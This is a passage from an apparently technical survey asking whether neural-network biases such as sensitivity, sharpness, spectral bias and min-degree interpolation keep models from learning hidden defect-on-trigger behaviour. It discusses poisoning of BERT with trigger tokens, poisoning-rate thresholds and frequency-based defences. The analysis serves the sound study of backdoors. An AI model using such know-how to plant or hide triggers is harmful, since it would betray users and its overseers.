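In the running example, suppose the labels follow the rare-trigger policy, so the training data include some defections. When a noisy string contains the full 20-bit pattern, the original string had it too with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which falls below one half once p exceeds 3.4%. Above that noise level, the best guess for every string is "comply", so the clean policy is optimal even though the labels came from the rare-trigger policy.

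Longer patterns are more fragile under noise, the reverse of their ranking by average sensitivity. A 5-bit pattern survives noise up to about 13%, and a 40-bit pattern only up to 1.7%. But the incentive to drop the trigger is tiny. At a noise rate of p = 5%, the rare-trigger policy makes 1.2 errors per million noisy strings and the clean policy makes 0.95, so a learner would need an enormous amount of data to detect the difference.

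Noise could also work against a trigger that never appears in the original inputs, by completing the pattern in a string that was labelled "comply". With 5% noise and otherwise uniform inputs, this would happen about once in 1.6 million strings. It would happen much more often if ordinary inputs tended to almost match the trigger.

The usual argument about noise concerns networks trained on clean inputs, and the rare-trigger policy scores very well under it. If such a network has error rate ε on clean inputs, its error rate on noisy inputs is at most ε plus p times its average sensitivity. At p = 5%, the second term is 1.9×10⁻⁶ for the running example.

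### Layer norm and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin's theory explains why transformers have trouble with highly sensitive functions. Each position in a transformer gathers information from the others through attention, which takes a weighted average. In an average over n positions, a single bit usually shifts the result by only about 1/n. To compute PARITY, the network must flip its output in response to that small shift, for every bit of every input.

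Layer norm makes this possible. This standard step divides a vector of activations by their standard deviation. When the activations are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, so the division greatly magnifies small differences. The blowup is the product of this magnification across all layers. Hahn and Rofin prove that a highly sensitive function needs large weights, a large blowup or both. On long inputs, a slight change to the weights usually makes the activations less equal, which shrinks the blowup, and the network then computes a much less sensitive function.

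They measure this fragility by sharpness, which is the mean squared change in output, over all inputs, when the weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. For a sufficiently wide network with outputs between −1 and 1, in the limit of long inputs,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / 2n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For PARITY the right-hand side is ½. If the clean policy is constant, the rare-trigger policy has an average sensitivity of at most 2nα, so the floor on its sharpness is at most α. In the running example the floor is 1.9×10⁻⁷. (If the outputs are exactly +1 and −1, the theorem holds without the 2, and every floor doubles.)

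This doesn't prove that the rare-trigger policy sits in a flat minimum, because its sharpness could be above the floor. But even an extremely fragile trigger would add very little to average sharpness. Suppose every small change to the weights erased the trigger and had no other effect. The output on trigger inputs would move from −1 to +1, a squared change of 4, and the sharpness would be 4α, or 3.8×10⁻⁶. So if training favours minima with low average sharpness, that preference would put almost no pressure on it to avoid the trigger.

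In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY and was orders of magnitude lower for MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN. Hahn and Rofin discarded any network whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001, to make sure the rest had learned their functions. A network trained on the running example could still pass this test without ever responding to the trigger, because its error would be only about one in a million.

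They also trained transformers on part of a random function of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The transformers filled in the missing values, and the completed function was less sensitive than the original. New transformers trained on the completed function reached flatter minima than those trained on the original. A random function of ten bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, and changing its value on one string moves that average by at most 0.02. The experiment therefore shows a tendency across hundreds of strings, which is compatible with almost any behaviour on a single string.

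### A bound for individual inputs

Hahn and Rofin also prove a bound for individual inputs, which looks more promising because the rare-trigger policy has sensitivity 20 on every trigger input. If s is the sensitivity at an input,

s / (C √(n log n)) ≤ (blowup at the input)² + (mean squared blowup at its neighbours)

where C is a constant that grows with the size of the weights. The bound holds for all but a fraction H/n² of inputs, where H is the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step in each layer. With 100 bits and one head, the exceptions can make up one input in 10,000. In the running example, the trigger inputs and the near misses together make up one input in 50,000. The exceptions can therefore include every input at which the policy has any sensitivity.

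The bound would have little effect even if it did cover the trigger inputs. By definition the right-hand side is always greater than 2, and C is at least 1, so on 100 bits the bound requires no unusual blowup unless an input has a sensitivity of at least 43. Pattern triggers shorter than 43 bits are therefore too short for the bound to matter. A pattern of 43 or more bits occurs on fewer than one input in eight trillion, so the exceptions can easily include every input that contains it.

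Some exceptions are unavoidable, as Hahn and Rofin show with the function OR, which outputs 1 if any bit is 1. At the all-zeros string its sensitivity is n, the number of bits, since flipping any of them changes the output. At the n neighbouring strings it is 1, and everywhere else it is 0. OR is a rare-trigger policy whose only trigger is the all-zeros string. On 100 bits its average sensitivity is 1.6×10⁻²⁸.

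A transformer can compute OR with a single attention layer. Each 1 gets a high attention score and each 0 a low one, so if the string contains any 1s, together they receive nearly all the attention, and the rest of the layer only has to detect whether a 1 is present. The scores need to grow only as fast as log n, where n is the string's length. If 20 designated positions also get much higher scores than the rest, the same design can detect when all 20 contain 0s. Transformers can therefore represent some rare triggers very easily, though this doesn't show that training would produce them.

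The difficulty with PARITY also disappears when a network can write out intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin prove that each step then has bounded sensitivity for inputs of any length, and they find low sharpness for PARITY even on strings of about 300 bits. A model that writes out intermediate results could therefore use a highly sensitive trigger condition, such as the parity of a long string.

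### Counting insensitive inputs

A function that is slightly sensitive on every input can have the same average sensitivity as one that is very sensitive on a few inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the sensitivity profile, which counts the inputs at each sensitivity from 0 to n. In the running example, about one input in a million has sensitivity 20, about 19 in a million have sensitivity 1, and the rest have sensitivity 0.

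Their main theorem concerns transformers with random weights. If the network has L layers and its activation vectors have D entries, then with probability 1 it has at least

n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero, once n is large enough. A function with fewer insensitive inputs than this takes up no volume in the space of possible weights. PARITY and FIRST have none at all, so the theorem excludes both on long inputs.

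The rare-trigger policy passes easily. With a constant clean policy and a k-bit pattern, the trigger inputs and near misses make up a fraction (k + 1)2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, which leaves

1 − (k + 1)2⁻ᵏ

insensitive. For k = 1 this is zero, as it is for FIRST. For k = 2 it is a quarter, and for k = 20 it is 99.998%. Any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ strings eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, so the theorem allows every pattern trigger of two or more bits, and longer patterns pass by a wider margin.

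| Function on 100 bits | Average sensitivity divided by n | Insensitive inputs | Excluded on long inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 1 | none | yes |
| FIRST | 0.01 | none | yes |
| MAJORITY | 0.08 | 84% | no |
| 20-bit trigger | 3.8×10⁻⁷ | 99.998% | no |

The clean policy doesn't have to be constant. Adding a trigger set of probability α to any clean policy can change the sensitivity of at most a fraction (n + 1)α of inputs, or about one in 10,000 for the α and n of the running example. So if the clean policy has comfortably more insensitive inputs than needed, the rare-trigger policy does too.

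Passing this test doesn't mean that a function is learnable. Kövér and colleagues leave open whether having many insensitive inputs guarantees learnability, and only conjecture that MAJORITY takes up a positive volume. Transformers can also learn a function that fails the test, at least at practical lengths, since every transformer they trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. For a model with the dimensions that Hahn and Rofin quote for LLaMA 7B (4,096 entries and 32 layers), the theorem requires about n⁵⁹ insensitive inputs. This exceeds the total number of strings until n reaches about 535, so the theorem can't apply to shorter inputs.

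Another result does exclude the rare-trigger policy. In practice, layer norm includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, but the main theorem sets this constant to zero. If the constant is positive, the blowup is bounded, and the effect of any single bit shrinks like 1/n. On long enough inputs, a transformer with bounded weights then can't compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence. This excludes the trigger, but it also excludes FIRST, MAJORITY and every clean policy that responds to its input. Trained transformers do respond to their inputs, so this limit can't be what keeps triggers out of them.

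### How often random networks make exceptions

The theorems on sensitivity rule out some functions, but they don't give the odds between two functions that both remain possible, such as the clean policy and the rare-trigger policy. Training data without triggers may not change those odds. A rough model of training is to draw networks with random weights until one fits the data. Both policies fit data without triggers, so in this model the odds between them are the same after training as before. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that gradient training reaches functions with roughly the probabilities this procedure would give.

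Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, calculated some of these probabilities exactly for a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each of its n input bits (0 or 1) by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is positive. They proved that the number of inputs with output 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other weights' signs and of all the weights' magnitudes.

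A two-bit example shows why. Suppose the weights have magnitudes 2 and 1, with random signs.

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1 | none | 0 |
| −2, +1 | 01 | 1 |
| +2, −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
| +2, +1 | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |

Each combination of signs has probability ¼ and gives a different number. The proof shows that the same holds for any magnitudes and any number of bits, except for ties, which have probability zero.

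If output 1 means "defect", only one function, the clean policy, never defects, and it has probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are n functions that defect on exactly one input, because a perceptron of this kind can output 1 on a single input only if that input contains exactly one 1. Together they also have probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average each is n times less likely than the clean policy. On 100-bit inputs, a policy with one particular exception is therefore about 100 times less likely than the clean policy. This penalty is much larger than average sensitivity would suggest, but still modest.

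But a random perceptron that complies on a million test inputs almost certainly still has exceptions. Suppose we draw random perceptrons and keep only those that comply on a million random 100-bit inputs. Before this filter, every defection rate is equally likely, and a perceptron with rate α passes with probability (1 − α)^1,000,000. Among those that pass, the average defection rate is about one in a million, and the chance that a perceptron never defects is about 8×10⁻²⁵. No single function is more likely than the policy that never defects, but so many functions have rare exceptions that together they have almost all the probability.

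These exceptions are whatever inputs happen to lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they need not look like a hidden goal or even a recognisable trigger. Changing the network also changes how likely nearly constant functions are. Mingard and colleagues showed that adding a threshold to the perceptron makes them more likely, and proved that adding layers does the same for very wide networks.

They measure closeness to a constant by the entropy of the outputs, which is 0 bits for the clean policy, 0.00002 for the running example and 1 for FIRST. A stronger bias towards low entropy would therefore favour the rare-trigger policy almost as much as the clean policy. It would reduce rare exceptions only if the extra probability went to functions with no exceptions.

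## How spectral bias treats triggers that appear in the training data

The random-network model of training leaves out the order in which a network learns things. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in many small steps, and networks usually fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. This tendency, called spectral bias, concerns errors on the training data, so it applies directly to a trigger only if some training inputs contain it, for example because an attacker added them. Such a trigger can be one of the first things a network learns or one of the last, depending on how the inputs are encoded and how many training inputs contain the trigger.

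### Low frequencies first

The term "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), who trained a six-layer network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. After training, random changes to the weights also damaged the fit to high frequencies much more than the fit to low ones. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same order of learning in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They also used this order to explain why networks generalise badly on PARITY, a function made up entirely of high frequencies.

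The usual explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel. This is a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the network's output at input x. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training, and its eigenfunctions then determine how the error shrinks. An eigenfunction is a pattern of errors across inputs that a training step makes smaller without changing its shape. If uᵢ are the eigenfunctions, λᵢ their eigenvalues, aᵢ the initial error along each one and η the step size, then

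error after t steps = Σ aᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ uᵢ

The error along that eigenfunction halves in about 7 steps when ηλ is 0.1 and in about 6,900 steps when ηλ is 0.0001. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that the error along each eigenfunction shrinks at its own rate. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derived an exact formula of the same form for a simple network. The network learns low frequencies first because their eigenfunctions usually have the largest eigenvalues.

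Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, analyzed uniformly random bit strings. For fully connected networks, the eigenfunctions are the parities of the Fourier expansion, and all parities of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. As the number of bits n grows, the eigenvalue at a fixed degree d shrinks like 1/nᵈ.

The running example would be extremely hard for a network of this kind to learn from uniform data. The network has to learn the policy's degree-10 terms, because the lower-degree terms alone still give "comply" on trigger inputs. A 100-bit string has about 17 trillion parities of degree 10, all with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of all parities sum to a fixed total, K(x, x), so each degree-10 eigenvalue can be at most one 17-trillionth of that total. The constant function's eigenvalue normally stays a fixed share of the total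 however long the strings are. The degree-10 terms therefore take trillions of times as many steps to learn as the constant.

That estimate assumes unlimited data. A real training set of ten million random strings would contain about ten trigger inputs, and a wide enough network could eventually fit their labels one by one. But this would do little to teach the network to defect on other trigger inputs. Two trigger inputs agree on about 60 of their 100 bits, compared with about 50 for two random strings, so a training step that moves the network's output on one trigger input towards "defect" affects its output on another only slightly more than on ordinary inputs.

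Spectral bias is stronger in some networks than in others. For fully connected networks in general, Yang and Salman proved only a weak version, in which the eigenvalue never rises with degree among even degrees, and separately among odd degrees, but can stay level. In a 32-layer network with large random weights and an S-shaped activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit), they found that the kernel for training only the last layer had equal eigenvalues at all odd degrees. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that smooth activation functions strengthen the bias compared with piecewise-linear ones, at least for smooth curves in one dimension. An overview, *Spectral methods* (2026), describes the kernel account as an explanation for certain situations and some architectures.

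### Fewer examples mean slower learning

The running example has a second disadvantage because triggers are rare in uniform data. Training minimises an average over examples, so a region of inputs with few examples contributes little to each step.

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out how much this matters. For inputs on a circle, they proved that a wave of frequency κ takes a number of steps of order

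κ² / p*

apart from logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density of training data anywhere on the circle. On a sphere in d-dimensional space, they conjectured from experiments that the time grows like κᵈ/p*. Halving the density thus doubles the learning time at any frequency.

Basri and colleagues tested whether learning speed is proportional to data density by training a two-layer network on a circle with three regions, whose densities were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The network learned the denser regions 1.96 and 3.89 times as fast as the sparsest one. On an ordinary sphere, where one half had two, three or four times the density of the other, the speed ratios were 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, below the predicted 2, 3 and 4. They attribute the difference to sampling.

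The density of training data can affect what a network learns first more than frequency does. In one example, a network needed 40 passes through the data to fit a slow wave where data were sparse, by which time it had fitted most of a fast wave where data were dense. Similarly, a network could learn fine details of ordinary inputs before a very simple response to a rare trigger.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts the next token from the current one, with a separate input coordinate for each token. Each token's eigenvalue equals its frequency in the data, so gradient descent takes a thousand times as many steps to learn what follows a token that is a thousand times rarer.

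But that result is for plain gradient descent, and language models are usually trained with Adam, which evens out the size of the changes to different weights. Kunstner and Bach analysed sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step. On data with realistic word frequencies, the number of steps needed for high accuracy grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size under gradient descent, but only with its square root under sign descent. They estimate that sign descent needs about a hundred times fewer steps for common vocabulary sizes. Real language models may therefore learn rare triggers faster than the kernel formula suggests.

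### Three meanings of frequency

"Frequency" can mean how quickly a function's output changes with its input, or how often an input occurs. In research on backdoors in image classifiers, it can also mean how fine a visual pattern is. These senses are easy to confuse, and the same trigger can be high-frequency in one sense and low-frequency in another.

| Meaning | High when | Example of a high value |
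|---|---|---|
| Response frequency | small changes to the input often change the output | PARITY |
| Image frequency | brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels | a fine checkerboard |
| Rate of occurrence | many inputs contain the trigger | a trigger in 10% of training data |

Xu and colleagues stress that spectral bias concerns response frequency. A checkerboard in the corner of a photograph has a high image frequency, but a network can detect it by adding the pixels with alternating signs and applying a threshold. The output switches only once as the checkerboard gets stronger, so the response frequency is low. But a policy that defects whenever an image's total brightness is even has a very high response frequency, although its trigger needs no visible pattern.

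Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, studied how eight existing triggers affect image frequency, including a white square, a watermark and a faint overlay of another picture. All eight left unusual amounts of fine detail in the image. The researchers then trained a detector on the frequency spectra of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, although it had seen none of the eight triggers in training. For the white square on small photographs, it caught 90.5%, whereas a detector trained on raw pixels caught 1.4%.

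This does not mean that such triggers are hard for a network to learn. Zeng and colleagues also designed smooth triggers without the extra fine detail, and those worked as backdoors too.

### A planted trigger in BERT

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured response frequency directly and concluded that triggers are low-frequency. They trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. In one version of the data, the triggers were the rare tokens "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq", inserted at random places. In another, the trigger was the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". The attacker gave all the triggered reviews the same label, and by default they made up 10% of the training data.

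The models were about 91% accurate on ordinary reviews, but gave the attacker's label to 95% of test reviews with the trigger words and 99.9% of those with the trigger sentence.

Wu and colleagues measured frequency with a filter that Xu and colleagues had developed. For each review, the filter takes a weighted average of the model's outputs over the data. Reviews whose embeddings (the vectors that represent their tokens) are closer get more weight, given by exp(−distance²/8). This average is the low-frequency part of the output, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. Wu and colleagues applied the filter separately to ordinary reviews, which give the clean mapping, and to triggered reviews, which give the trigger mapping.

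The trigger mapping's low-frequency share stayed close to 1 throughout training, and its high-frequency share was typically about a hundred times smaller than the clean mapping's. The model also learned the trigger mapping faster. Its error on that mapping fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly, while its error on the clean mapping fell gradually. Wu and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the trigger mapping's lower frequency.

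### What the filter leaves out

The trigger mapping is low-frequency almost by construction. Every triggered review has the same target label, so any weighted average of these labels equals that label, leaving no high-frequency part. Once the model has learned to give nearly the same output on all triggered reviews, the high-frequency share of its output must also be close to zero.

The result would be the same for a trigger that is very hard to learn. Suppose the attacker picked 692 reviews at random, a tenth of the training set, and gave them all the same label. No rule would separate them from the rest, so the model would have to memorise them individually. But the filter, applied only to those 692 reviews, would find no high-frequency part in their labels. PARITY is the most sensitive function of all, but it is constant among strings with an odd number of 1s and among strings with an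 even number, so measuring either group alone would also give it a frequency of zero.

In both PARITY and a trigger policy, the high-frequency part is in the switch between the two groups. In the running example, the policy has one constant value on trigger inputs and another on all other inputs, and the terms of degree 1 to 20 exist only because these values differ. To measure the switch in BERT, one could apply the filter to a mixture of ordinary and triggered reviews, or compare how far a trigger moves a review in embedding space with how much it changes the output. Xu and colleagues did mix all ten classes when they applied the filter to images.

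The difference in learning speed is better evidence. Ordinary reviews outnumbered triggered ones nine to one, so rarity alone would have made the trigger slower to learn. Since the model learned it faster, something about the trigger must have been much easier to learn than the sentiment of a review.

Wu and colleagues also built a defence on the frequency explanation. It has three components:

- Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.
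- Scaling stretches the inputs to some of those matrices, so that the clean mapping varies more slowly relative to them and becomes easier to learn.
- Gradient alignment steers each training step towards the direction computed from a few trusted examples, 96 in the case of BERT.

They tested the components in different combinations on SST-2, with these rates of attack success:

| Defence | Trigger words | Trigger sentence |
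|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 65.6% | 96.2% |
| Low-rank adaptation and scaling | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Low-rank adaptation and alignment | 24.9% | 20.1% |
| All three | 12.9% | 19.0% |

Scaling is the only component that comes from the frequency explanation. Adding it to the other two raises accuracy on ordinary reviews from about 83% to 87%. It also reduces attack success, but the trusted examples reduce it more. On a collection of news articles, the trigger sentence still worked 99.9% of the time after low-rank adaptation with scaling, and adding alignment cut this to 3.9%. The success of the full defence therefore only weakly supports the frequency explanation.

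*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding, which it attributes to a backdoor mapping many inputs to one output, while the clean task maps many inputs to many outputs. Its method computes the gradient for each training example, applies a cosine transform to it and groups the examples by the result. The method found 92% to 100% of poisoned examples and cut attack success to almost zero. However, the transform measures how the numbers vary across the rows and columns of the gradient, which is different from response frequency, so the method's success doesn't show that the trigger itself is a low-frequency function.

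### One token can be a single direction

The encoding of text explains the fast learning better. Each token in a vocabulary of 32,768 can be numbered with 15 bits. In those bits, a policy that responds to "cf" at a particular position is a 15-bit pattern trigger and has degree 15. But BERT first converts each token into an embedding, a vector with 768 entries, rather than working with the bits.

Suppose each of the 768 entries in a token's embedding were +1 or −1 at random. The dot product of the "cf" embedding with itself would be 768, while its dot product with another token's embedding would typically be within about 28 of zero. Over an SST-2 review of average length, 19 tokens, without "cf", these dot products would typically sum to within about 120 of zero. Adding one "cf" would raise the sum by 768, so a threshold of 400 would separate almost all reviews with "cf" from those without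 it.

This detector measures the input along a single direction, and its output changes only once along that direction. A function of degree 15 in the bits is close to a degree-1 function of the embeddings. The same method works for real embeddings, which aren't random, if the token's embedding stands out from the rest. Sentiment is harder to detect this way because it depends on many words and on combinations such as "not good".

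This weakens Belrose and Pope's point about subtle cues. A two-letter token is subtle to a human reader, but it can move the input a long way in the coordinates the network uses.

Wu and colleagues also tested a Bible-like writing style as a trigger. In BERT it worked 77% of the time on SST-2, less often than the trigger words or sentence. In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, it worked about 99% of the time. They attribute the difference to the larger models' greater capacity. Alternatively, the larger models may already represent writing style in a form that a simple detector can use, which would make a style trigger lower-frequency for them than for BERT.

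Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give a formula for the effect of coordinates. They consider polynomials in the principal directions of the data, which are the directions along which the inputs vary independently. The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree d is approximately

λ = c_d × (the product of the variances along the directions it uses)

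where c_d depends on the network and the degree, and a direction counts once for each power in which it appears. If the data vary four times as much along one direction as along another, the network learns a linear function of that direction four times as fast, and a quadratic function 16 times as fast. High degree is therefore a smaller disadvantage along directions with a lot of variation.

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found that it predicts kernels well on several sets of real images. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) had pointed out that the older theory covered evenly spread data, while most real data are clustered, and the formula helps fill that gap. Ordinary fully connected networks, whose kernel changes during training, also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

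### What this predicts for a planted trigger

In the running example, planting the trigger in the training data changes the prediction. Suppose an attacker writes the pattern of k = 20 bits into a share p of the random training strings and labels those strings "defect". A triggered string matches all 20 pattern bits, while an ordinary string matches about 10. The number of matching bits is a degree-1 function, so if triggered strings are common enough, the model can learn to tell the two groups apart by this count, without any degree-10 terms.

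The linear function with the smallest mean squared error has this value on a triggered string:

1 − 2p − 2pk(1 − p) / (1 + pk)

It is negative, which means "defect", once p exceeds 1/(k + 2). For a 20-bit pattern the threshold is 4.5%.

| Share of training strings with the trigger | Variance along the pattern | Best linear output on a triggered string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.0 | 0.99996 |
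| 1% | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 4.5% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | −0.40 |

The table gives the variance along the direction that counts matching bits, and a bit outside the pattern has variance 1. When the share is 10%, a network should learn that direction 2.7 times as fast as any bit outside the pattern, according to the formula of Karkada and colleagues. At that share, the linear function also complies on more than 99.8% of ordinary strings.

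Longer patterns are easier to learn in this setting because they make triggered strings stand out more. The threshold falls from 8.3% for 10 bits to 2.4% for 40 bits. On uniform data, longer patterns are harder to learn.

These thresholds apply only to linear functions of bits, and a network that also uses higher-degree terms could learn the trigger from fewer examples. Zhao and colleagues found a similar dependence on the share of poisoned data in language models, though with different triggers. Backdoor behaviour began when about 2% of the data was poisoned and became pronounced at around 10%.

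Spectral bias therefore offers little protection against a trigger that stands out in the network's coordinates and has plenty of training examples, since the network may learn it before the main task. It protects much better against a pattern of scattered bits that occurs once in a million inputs. Spectral bias does not directly predict how the network will treat a trigger with no training examples.

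## What networks do on trigger inputs they never saw in training

When no training input contains the trigger, the clean policy and the rare-trigger policy have the same training loss. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an extreme version of this situation. They divide all strings of n bits into a seen part and an unseen part, train a network on the seen part until it fits every label, and examine its outputs on the unseen part. Many functions, which they call interpolators, fit the seen part exactly. Which one the network learns depends on the biases of its architecture and training procedure.

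They found that several kinds of network come close to the min-degree interpolator. This is the function that fits the training data with the least Fourier weight on high degrees, comparing weights from the highest degree down. A preference for low frequencies is therefore most likely to count against hidden conditional behaviour in this setting.

### A bit that never changes in training

Suppose that x₁ = 1 in every training input and that the label is always x₂. The network could learn x₂. It could also learn x₁x₂, which gives the same answers as long as x₁ = 1. In fact it could learn

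x₂ + (1 − x₁)Δ(x)

for any function Δ, because the added term is zero on every training input. Setting Δ = −x₂ gives x₁x₂.

If x₂ is the clean policy, x₁x₂ defects whenever x₁ = −1, since it then outputs the opposite of x₂. The clean policy has degree 1 and the defecting policy has degree 2, so the min-degree interpolator is x₂, which does not depend on the frozen bit x₁.

The trigger x₁ = −1 never occurs in training, but it covers half of all bit strings, so it affects average sensitivity, which is 1 for x₂ and 2 for x₁x₂. A 20-bit pattern can also be absent from training, but it is rare among all bit strings. The table compares the two triggers when the clean policy copies a bit outside the trigger.

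| Trigger | Share of training inputs | Share of all strings | Rise in average sensitivity | Degree without and with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen bit | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 20-bit pattern | 0 | about 1 in a million | 3.8×10⁻⁵ | 1 and 21 |

A trigger can also be common in training but rare among all strings, as when a planted 20-bit pattern appears in 10% of the training data but only a millionth of all strings. The network's evidence about a trigger depends on how often it appears in training, but the trigger's contribution to average sensitivity depends on its frequency under the uniform distribution.

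### Why a tiny high-degree term counts

To find the min-degree interpolator, Abbe and colleagues compare functions by their degree profiles. A function's degree profile lists its Fourier weights from the highest degree to the lowest, and the first entry at which two profiles differ determines their order.

In the running example, the clean policy always complies, so its weight at degree 20 is zero. The rare-trigger policy's weight at that degree is 4α², or 3.6×10⁻¹², which is enough to disqualify it no matter how similar the two policies are at every other degree.

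No real network follows this rule exactly, but a random features model comes close. This is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training changes only the output weights. (It behaves much like the very wide networks in the kernel account of spectral bias.) If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the interpolator that needs the smallest ones. In a sufficiently wide model, this is the function that minimises

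Σ (coefficient of S)² × price(|S|)

over all subsets S of the bits. The price of a degree-d term grows like nᵈ.

Average sensitivity multiplies each squared coefficient only by its degree, so the trigger's degree-20 term adds 20 × 3.6×10⁻¹², or about 7×10⁻¹¹. In the random features model, when the features have a mean square of 1, the multiplier at degree 20 is at least the number of ways to choose 20 bits out of 100, or about 5.4×10²⁰. The penalty for the same term is therefore at least 2 billion, whereas the penalty for a constant doesn't grow with n. This graded preference for low degrees disfavors even a trigger that occurs once in a million strings.

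It also penalizes long patterns the most, which is the opposite of their ranking by average sensitivity. For a single frozen bit, the penalty on x₁x₂ is only about n times that on x₂, so the interpolator with the lowest penalty is a mixture of the two, in which x₁x₂ has a share of order 1/n.

### A case where the low-degree function misbehaves

In the frozen-bit example, the clean policy is the lowest-degree function that fits. Abbe and colleagues also give an example in which it isn't. Three voters each vote +1 or −1, and the correct output is the majority. In the training data, the first two voters never both vote −1.

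Every training input then satisfies (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, which means that x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this into the Fourier expansion of majority replaces the degree-3 term with terms of degree 1 and 2. The result is the min-degree interpolator:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

The min-degree interpolator gives (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/2 = +1 at the unseen input (−1, −1, +1), where the majority is −1. It gives −3 at the other unseen input, (−1, −1, −1), which has the right sign. If majority is the clean policy, a network that learns this interpolator gives the wrong answer on an eighth of all strings, even though its training data contained no wrong answers and nobody planted a trigger.

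Average sensitivity favours the same mistake. The sign of the min-degree interpolator's output is +1 if the first two votes are both +1, and otherwise matches the third vote. This rule has an average sensitivity of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for majority.

The errors can be much larger when more of the input space is missing from training. Abbe and colleagues consider the parity of many bits, with training strings that have a limited number of −1s. For 15 bits and at most six −1s, the min-degree interpolator has a constant term of 3,003, so its mean squared error over all strings exceeds nine million. A preference for low degree therefore does not guarantee sensible behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. It favours the clean policy over a policy with a trigger only if the clean policy has the lower degree profile.

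### Which networks the theorems cover

Abbe and colleagues proved that three kinds of model learn the min-degree interpolator, or come arbitrarily close to it:

- Random features models do so for any function of a fixed number of bits, as the total number of bits and the width of the network both grow without limit. The activation function must be able to express all the relevant degrees.
- Diagonal linear networks of two or more layers, in which each input bit has its own chain of weights, do so for linear functions with one frozen bit, if the initial weights are small enough.
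- Two-layer fully connected linear networks do so in the same frozen-bit setting, with small initial weights and a condition on the relative sizes of the layers' weights.

In linear networks, a bit frozen at 1 during training has the same effect as a bias, the constant that a layer adds to its output. If the target includes a constant, the network could fit it with either the frozen bit or its biases. With small initial weights, the last layer's bias changes much faster than the other parameters because its gradient isn't multiplied by other small weights. By the time those weights have grown, the bias has fit most of the constant, so the frozen bit contributes almost nothing.

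The activation condition matters in practice because ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, doesn't meet it. In one experiment, the target included x₁x₄x₅x₆, and x₁ was always 1 in training. A random features model with ReLU learned x₁x₄x₅x₆ and the lower-degree x₄x₅x₆ with equal coefficients, so the two terms cancel when x₁ is −1.

None of these theorems covers transformers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) describes the evidence for transformers as limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. The paper's own theorem covers a transformer, and shows that an idealised learner can generalise well on functions with low degree and few nonzero Fourier coefficients. But it bounds the error on new inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply to inputs that training excluded.

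### What transformers learned

The transformer experiments are fairly convincing for the tasks they cover. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on all the seen 15-bit strings, with ten runs per task. Every position could attend to every other. On each of three main tasks, the network learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator.

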